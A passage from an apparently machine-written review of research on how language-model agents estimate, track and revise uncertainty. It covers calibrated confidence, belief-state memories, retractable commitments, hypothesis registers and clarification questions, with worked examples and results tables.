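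He and colleagues argue instead for putting the decision inside the model, so that a user can state the threshold without needing a separate program or a calibration set. They also found that RLCR's confidence moved in steps of ten percentage points, so an outside rule couldn't act on finer differences. Rodriguez and Rohrbach have since shown that training can produce finer values, which weakens the second argument. The comparison at 30 billion parameters also used RLCR's confidence as stated, and calibrating it first might have narrowed the gap.

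For questions with a definite answer, the evidence so far favours the outside rule, mainly because it is easier to adjust and to check. But a program that only withholds answers can't help the dog's owner, who needs the model to ask what the dog weighs. A developer could train the model to ask for missing facts and leave the threshold for answering to a program.

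## Can an agent be trained to carry several hypotheses through a task?

A coding agent that suspects two causes of a bug may have to keep track of both for dozens of steps, and after each step it must decide whether to run another check or write a patch. A program that only releases or withholds a finished answer doesn't help with remembering the hypotheses or choosing the next step. Researchers have mostly worked on these two problems separately. Some have built better memories for hypotheses, while others have improved how agents choose what to do next.

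In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) first estimate the probabilities that matter when an agent chooses between checking and committing, such as the chance that it can answer a question without looking it up. They put these estimates in the agent's prompt, along with the penalty for each check, and let it decide. A developer can stop there or go on to train the agent with the same information in the prompt.

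### Pandora's Box

To test whether a small model could use such figures at all, Ding and colleagues gave it a version of Pandora's Box. One of several closed boxes holds a prize worth 1, and each box has a known chance of holding it. The agent can guess which box has the prize straight away or look inside boxes first. A guess ends the game, and a wrong guess earns nothing. Each look multiplies the winnings by a discount factor *γ*, so if *γ* is 0.8, each look reduces them by a fifth.

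With two boxes, one look always reveals where the prize is, so looking is worth *γ*. Guessing is worth *p*, the probability that the prize is in the more likely box, so the agent should guess when *p* is above *γ*. If the boxes stand for the two possible causes of the bug, with A at 70%, the agent should patch for A straight away unless testing first would leave it with more than 70% of the reward.

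The paper states this rule for any number of boxes, but it can fail with three. Suppose they are equally likely and *γ* is 0.4. The rule says to look, because one third is less than 0.4. But the look will probably find an empty box, and the agent's best move is then to guess between the other two. Looking is therefore worth

0.4 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 0.267,

which is less than the 0.333 from guessing at once. The paper's appendix gives a correct method, which works backwards from the last remaining box, and the researchers scored the model against that one. The table shows how Qwen3-8B did in 100 games with three boxes.

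| What the model had | Games played optimally | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Neither probabilities nor written reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| Written reasoning only | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities only | 20% | 0.436 |
| Both | 94% | 0.625 |
| Perfect strategy | 100% | 0.649 |

In one game, the three boxes had a 4%, 68% and 28% chance of being the right one, and the discount factor was 0.2. With the probabilities and written reasoning, the model calculated that guessing was worth 0.68 and looking only 0.192, so it guessed. With the probabilities but no written reasoning, it looked in the 4% box first.

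A model without the probabilities had little chance of playing well, because its prompt didn't indicate which box was more likely. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can use good probabilities when it is given them, but in real tasks someone has to produce them.

### Searching or answering from memory

In the next experiment, Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 obscure factual questions and could search once before each answer. It was right 22.6% of the time without searching and 57.8% of the time when it always searched. Searching multiplied the reward by between 0.1 and 0.65. At 0.5, the expected reward for searching is about 0.29, so the model should answer from memory only if it has more than a 29% chance of being right.

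Ding and colleagues asked the model for its confidence, then corrected that number using a curve fitted to other questions with known answers. This cut the calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029.

| Strategy | Searched | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides, no written reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
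| Model decides after reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| The same, with corrected confidence | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Most of the improvement came from letting the model reason. Adding the corrected confidence improved the result by only 0.010, which could be chance, but it changed how the model chose. The model searched much more when the penalty for searching was low, whereas without the corrected confidence it tended to answer whenever it could produce a plausible name, mostly regardless of the penalty.

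### What ordinary reinforcement learning missed

The third task was to write code that answers a question about a data file, such as which user has the highest score. The agent didn't know which character separated the columns, which one marked quotations, or whether to skip the first line. It could test each setting, or run its code with a guess and see whether it worked. File names held clues. For example, a name containing "tsv" made tabs more likely. A tiny separate network, trained on 1,400 files, used the name to estimate how likely each option was for each setting. Its top choice for each setting was right 67% of the time, about as often as the clues allowed.

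The best strategy depends on the prices. If the settings are independent, the likeliest combination is right about 30% of the time (0.67³). Suppose each test and each run leaves 75% of the reward. If the agent runs its code first, and tests all three settings only if that fails, it earns on average

0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.75⁵ = 0.39.

If the agent tests everything first, its reward is 0.75⁴, or 0.32. But if one run reduces the reward as much as four tests, testing first is slightly better, at 0.133 compared with 0.125.

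Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't teach the agent to adapt in this way. It always ran a test before running code, whatever the penalties for each, although its training data contained the same link between names and formats. The untrained model never ran code first either, so training probably had few such attempts to reward. With the probabilities in the prompt, the agent ran code first more often when doing so carried a low penalty.

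| Training | Reward without probabilities | Reward with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.229 | 0.240 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.259 | 0.268 |

The trained agent's gain was statistically clear only when a run was penalized no more than a test. A fixed strategy of running code first with the predicted format did about as well at three of the four penalty ratios, and testing first did as well at the fourth. A developer who knew the penalties could therefore have got nearly the same reward by switching between these two strategies. Calibrate-Then-Act is more useful when nobody can write such strategies in advance.

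An agent can do worse with poor probabilities than with none. When Ding and colleagues gave every format the same probability, the reward fell to 0.251, below the 0.259 earned by the trained agent that saw no probabilities. When they put 95% on a wrong format, the reward fell to 0.203, below even the untrained agent's reward.

In all three tasks, a wrong final answer earns zero, so the tasks test whether an agent responds to the penalty for checking, but they don't test whether it becomes more careful when a mistake would do serious harm.

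### Carrying the belief as text

Calibrate-Then-Act supplies probabilities at the start, but on a long task the agent also has to revise them. Most agents keep their whole history in the prompt, which gets longer with every step. The alternative is a belief state, a short summary that the agent updates as it goes.

*PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to keep this summary as text. The summary contains the user's request, the current stage of the task, the actions tried during that stage, the actions available now and a few saved observations. At each step the model saves or discards the latest observation, updates the stage and picks an action. An 8-billion-parameter version completed 81.0% of tasks in eight simulated environments, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier system trained on the same examples.

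The summary accounts for only part of PABU's success. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the researchers first trained a small model that kept its full history. Replacing unhelpful actions in the training examples with helpful ones raised its success rate from 48.5% to 84.5%. Switching from the full history to the summary raised it to 90.0% and halved the amount of text the model read.

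Jiang and colleagues state that the summary is not a probabilistic estimate. It can record that the laptop wasn't on the dresser, but not that there is a 50% chance it is on the bed and a 30% chance it is on the shelf. PABU therefore helps an agent track its progress more than rival explanations.

### Carrying it as probabilities outside the model

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) keeps the hypotheses in a separate program that lists every possible state of the world with its probability. After each action, the program adjusts the probabilities for anything the action may have changed. It then multiplies each probability by how likely the new observation would be in that state, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The language model receives only these probabilities, not the history.

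They tested it on a standard puzzle with two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the safe door earns 10 and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses 1 and points to the correct door 85% of the time. After one sound, opening the door that seems safe is worth

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5.

A second matching sound raises the probability to 97%, and opening is then worth 6.7.

GPT-4o opened a door after the first sound in all 40 games, both when it saw only that sound and when it kept a written summary of its beliefs. It chose the safe door in 32 of them (80%). With the outside program, it listened 1.45 more times on average and chose the safe door in 38 (95%). But in another run of 25 games, the same system chose the safe door in 21 (84%), so the true advantage may be small.

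A second task, breaking into a simulated network with 64 possible states, was inconclusive, and the written summary had the highest average score. The paper's abstract lists six rival methods, ten variations of the system and a repeat on an open model, but the researchers acknowledge in the results section that they ran only two of the rivals and three of the variations, and did not run the repeat.

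The paper proves that these probabilities carry all the information from the history that an ideal agent needs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the language model will use them well, since a model that opened doors at random would also satisfy its conditions. The agent's choices also depend on the instruction in the prompt. Chattopadhayay and Halder describe prompting the model to maximize its expected immediate reward. That works with the tiger, because listening loses less than opening a door too soon. With the bug, when a wrong patch would do serious harm, the same instruction would make the agent leave the bug alone, because the benefit of a test comes only later.

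### Carrying it as vectors inside the model

*LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores the agent's belief as vectors, which are lists of numbers like a model's activations. One shared vector is meant to hold what the agent has established, and eight others, each with a weight, are meant to hold rival possibilities.

Keeping whole hypotheses, rather than a separate probability for each fact, lets an agent rule out impossible combinations of facts. Suppose a mug is in either the cabinet or the sink. If an agent stores "in the cabinet, 50%" and "in the sink, 50%" as independent facts, those probabilities imply a 25% chance that the mug is in both places and a 25% chance that it is in neither. If the agent instead keeps two competing hypotheses, one for each place, it rules out both of these impossible cases.

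After each action, LAMB scores every rival by how well it had predicted the result, relative to the average rival. It updates the shared vector using the action and the result, then updates each rival using the same information, the rival's score and the previous shared vector. A small network reads the updated vectors and assigns new weights. A Bayesian program would multiply each old weight by the probability that rival had assigned to the result. LAMB learns how to assign the weights instead, so they may not be accurate probabilities.

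The training examples include expert actions and the true state of the simulated world, which the vectors must help predict. When used, LAMB receives only the information an ordinary agent would receive. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld (a simulation of school science experiments) and the average progress in BabyAI (a navigation game) and Crafter (a survival game).

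| System | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BabyAI | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMB, built on Qwen3-8B | 92.5 | 83.5 | 89.6 | 58.6 |
| PABU | 86.5 | 61.5 | 89.6 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-8B trained with full history | 62.5 | 40.5 | 81.8 | 6.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, full history, untuned | 97.5 | 72.5 | 86.3 | 50.9 |

LAMB has a large lead over PABU in ScienceWorld, but the LAMB researchers measured it on 200 longer tasks they selected themselves, in an easy setting that removes navigation. Jiang and colleagues report 85.5 for PABU on a different selection of tasks, so that score can't be compared with either score in the table. The Crafter results come from only ten games. In ALFWorld, a general model with no special memory and no training on the task beat every trained system.

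### Do LAMB's vectors hold different hypotheses?

The most direct evidence comes from removing parts of LAMB and retraining it. In ALFWorld, the full system completed 95.5% of 200 tasks within 50 steps. Without the rivals it completed 90.5%, or ten fewer tasks, and without the shared vector it completed 93.5%. With no memory it still completed 82.0%, so most of these tasks don't require the agent to remember much.

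Ding and colleagues emphasize a larger drop, to 51.5%, when they replaced the structured memory with 12 ordinary vectors. But that version did far worse than one with no memory, so the vectors must have been misleading the agent. The comparison is weak evidence about whether a well-trained unstructured memory could match LAMB.

They also tested whether the eight rival vectors had become copies of one another. They fed each one to the language model by itself and compared the ten words it made most likely. On average, two vectors shared 74% of these words in the first layer and 31% in the last. This shows that the vectors differ, but two vectors could make different words likely and still represent the laptop as being in the same drawer. The test also covered only 12 moments of play.

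A model can encode information it never uses, so a better test would be to intervene on the hypotheses it encodes. Researchers could find a moment when the laptop is in the drawer under one hypothesis and on the shelf under another, then remove the first hypothesis. If the agent uses its hypotheses as intended, it should stop searching the drawer and still search the shelf. Researchers could also check whether the weights on the hypotheses are calibrated.

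LAMB's memory does seem to record failures well. In ALFWorld, 20% of PABU's actions repeated an action that had just failed, without fixing the cause, and LAMB never did this. The shared vector alone might account for that, without the rival hypotheses.

### Commitments the agent can take back

Open-ended research has no simulator to supply the true state, and nobody can list every possibility in advance. *DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) instead adds an explicit record to an existing research agent, without training the agent. The record is a graph that links sources to claims, claims to hypotheses, and hypotheses to the plans and draft passages that depend on them.

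Before the agent accepts a conclusion, GPT-4o estimates how far the conclusion would narrow the hypotheses, how much contrary information it would suppress, and how much work it would take to undo. DeepRewind averages the three estimates, then multiplies the average by the chance that later research would fail to expose a mistake. It blocks the conclusion if the resulting risk is 0.35 or higher. For example, if the average is 0.7 and later research has a 20% chance of exposing a mistake, the risk is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and DeepRewind blocks the conclusion. If the chance is 60%, the risk is 0.28, and the agent may accept the conclusion.

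If strong contrary evidence turns up later, DeepRewind retracts the conclusion and marks whatever depended on it as out of date. It keeps findings that have independent support. With this method, the coding agent would drop the plan built on cause A but keep the test results.

Across two benchmarks and four models, DeepRewind raised the share of expected findings in the final report by 3.6 percentage points on average. With GPT-5.4, the share rose from 36.5% to 40.3% on one benchmark. Precision rose by 3.1 points, so the reports didn't gain findings by becoming less selective.

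The paper also reports 59.1% fewer premature commitments, measured as the share of accepted conclusions that later evidence overturned. That figure is an average over three starting conditions and comes from GPT-4o alone.

| Starting belief | Overturned without DeepRewind | Overturned with it |
|---|---|---|
| The proposition under study | 31.7% | 13.1% |
| Most plausible of five rivals | 24.0% | 8.5% |
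| Least plausible of five rivals | 46.4% | 20.2% |

An agent could also lower this measure by looking for less contrary evidence, because unchallenged wrong conclusions don't count. The higher recall makes this explanation unlikely. Another experiment supports the result more directly. The researchers planted a misleading claim early in the task, and the agent avoided adopting it without independent support in 72% to 83% of runs with DeepRewind, compared with 38% to 61% without it. They didn't check whether GPT-4o's risk estimates were accurate, and they reported the best of a few settings.

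### A register of hypotheses

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) gives an agent a stricter record, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. Each hypothesis gets its own entry with a probability and a log of every change. The agent can change the probability only by attaching evidence and explaining its effect. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at 80% or above and as refuted only at 20% or below. It can also shelve, refine or merge hypotheses.

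In the coin experiments, a figure such as "cause A, 70%" didn't show how much evidence was behind it. The log addresses this by letting an agent or a human look up each test that changed the figure. In one run, GPT-5.5 investigated why a simulation favoured certain crystal structures. It first put a textbook explanation at 50%, then lowered it to 14% after testing. It raised another idea from 45% to 83% after two tests, and that idea became part of the final theory.

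Over three runs, an agent that made plans but had no register spent 83% of its relevant steps on tests and none on stating revised beliefs. It differed from the agent with the register partly because the register requires an agent to state a new probability with each piece of accepted evidence. The comparison didn't measure which agent reached better conclusions.

The protocol makes the agent record its probabilities but doesn't make them accurate. The agent chooses each new probability and judges whether its own evidence is good enough. Across three tasks, every hypothesis that started above 70% ended up supported. If the agent had been calibrated, about one in five hypotheses that started at 80% should have proved false. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have reserved high probabilities for good ideas, or may not have tested its favourites hard enough.

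Merging needs particular care because a merged hypothesis that keeps every claim from the originals can't be more probable than the least probable original. Yet the agent gave new hypotheses an average starting probability of 35% and merged ones 81%. These figures make sense only if merging narrows the original claims, for example by applying each one to fewer compounds.

The protocol also depends on a capable model. On the same task, GPT-5.5 proposed 14.7 hypotheses per run and settled all of them, while GPT-5.4-mini proposed 6.7 and left 36% unsettled.

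### When the user has the missing fact

All these methods assume that the agent can find the answer in its environment. Sometimes only the user has it, as with the dog's weight. A single confidence score doesn't show which case the agent is in. The agent may be unsure because many shirts fit the request, or because the user said only "find me a shirt".

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore has the agent state two figures at each step, one for its confidence in the next action and one for its uncertainty about what the user wants. If that uncertainty reaches a threshold, the agent asks the user. It should be high in the example of the dog's owner. In the bug example it should be low, even if the agent can't tell A from B, because the request is clear.

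Five models used this method on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked a necessary detail. On the household tasks, the average F1 score for asking was 73% higher than with a prompt that requested a single confidence figure, and 36% higher than with a version that also kept past confidence in memory. The method did best with every model on the shopping tasks and with four of the five on the household tasks.

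These are relative gains, and an agent that always asked would score 0.67 on such a mixture of tasks. The rival prompts also had no rule for asking a question when uncertain, so some of the gain may come from having any such rule. In ordinary use, far fewer than half of requests may lack a detail, so the same threshold could produce many needless questions.

With a fixed threshold, an agent also treats a question about a dose like one about the colour of a shirt. Training might help. Matsnev mentions SAGE-Agent, whose developers used reinforcement learning to teach it when to ask. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding and colleagues cite another method that trains a model to adjust its questions to a stated cost of asking.

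### What each method needs in advance

The methods differ most in how much somebody has to know before the agent starts.

| Method | What it needs in advance | Where the probabilities come from |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate-Then-Act | The possible unknowns, past cases and the price of each check | An estimator fitted to past cases |
| PABU | Successful runs labelled with stages of progress | It has none |
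| Belief-State Engine | Every possible state, the effects of actions and the reliability of observations | Bayes' rule |
| LAMB | A simulator that reveals the true state during training | A trained network |
| DeepRewind | Risk thresholds | GPT-4o's estimates and fixed formulas |
| Hypothesis Evolution Protocol | Tools for testing hypotheses | The agent's own judgement |
| Matsnev's prompt | A threshold for asking | The agent's own judgement |

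For common bugs, a company with good records could use Calibrate-Then-Act. Past cases would show how often each cause occurs, and the company knows how long its tests take. The Belief-State Engine would also need data on how often each cause produces each error message, which few companies record.

An unfamiliar bug is harder because the true cause may not be on the list. Suppose an outside program starts with cause A at 70% and cause B at 30%, then receives a message that appears in 1% of bugs with cause A and 0.5% of bugs with cause B. It raises A to 82%, although the message is rare for both causes. If the program had instead kept 10% for "something else", split the other 90% in the same proportions, and assumed that such a message appears in 20% of those other bugs, it would now give "something else" 72% and A only 23%. The agent should then look for new causes before patching anything.

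DeepRewind and the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol let an agent add a new cause partway through a task, but they depend on a language model's own estimates. The Belief-State Engine calculates probabilities correctly, but only for a fixed list of causes. A developer could combine the two approaches by having the agent propose causes and a program update their probabilities, with "something else" always on the list. None of these studies tested that combination.
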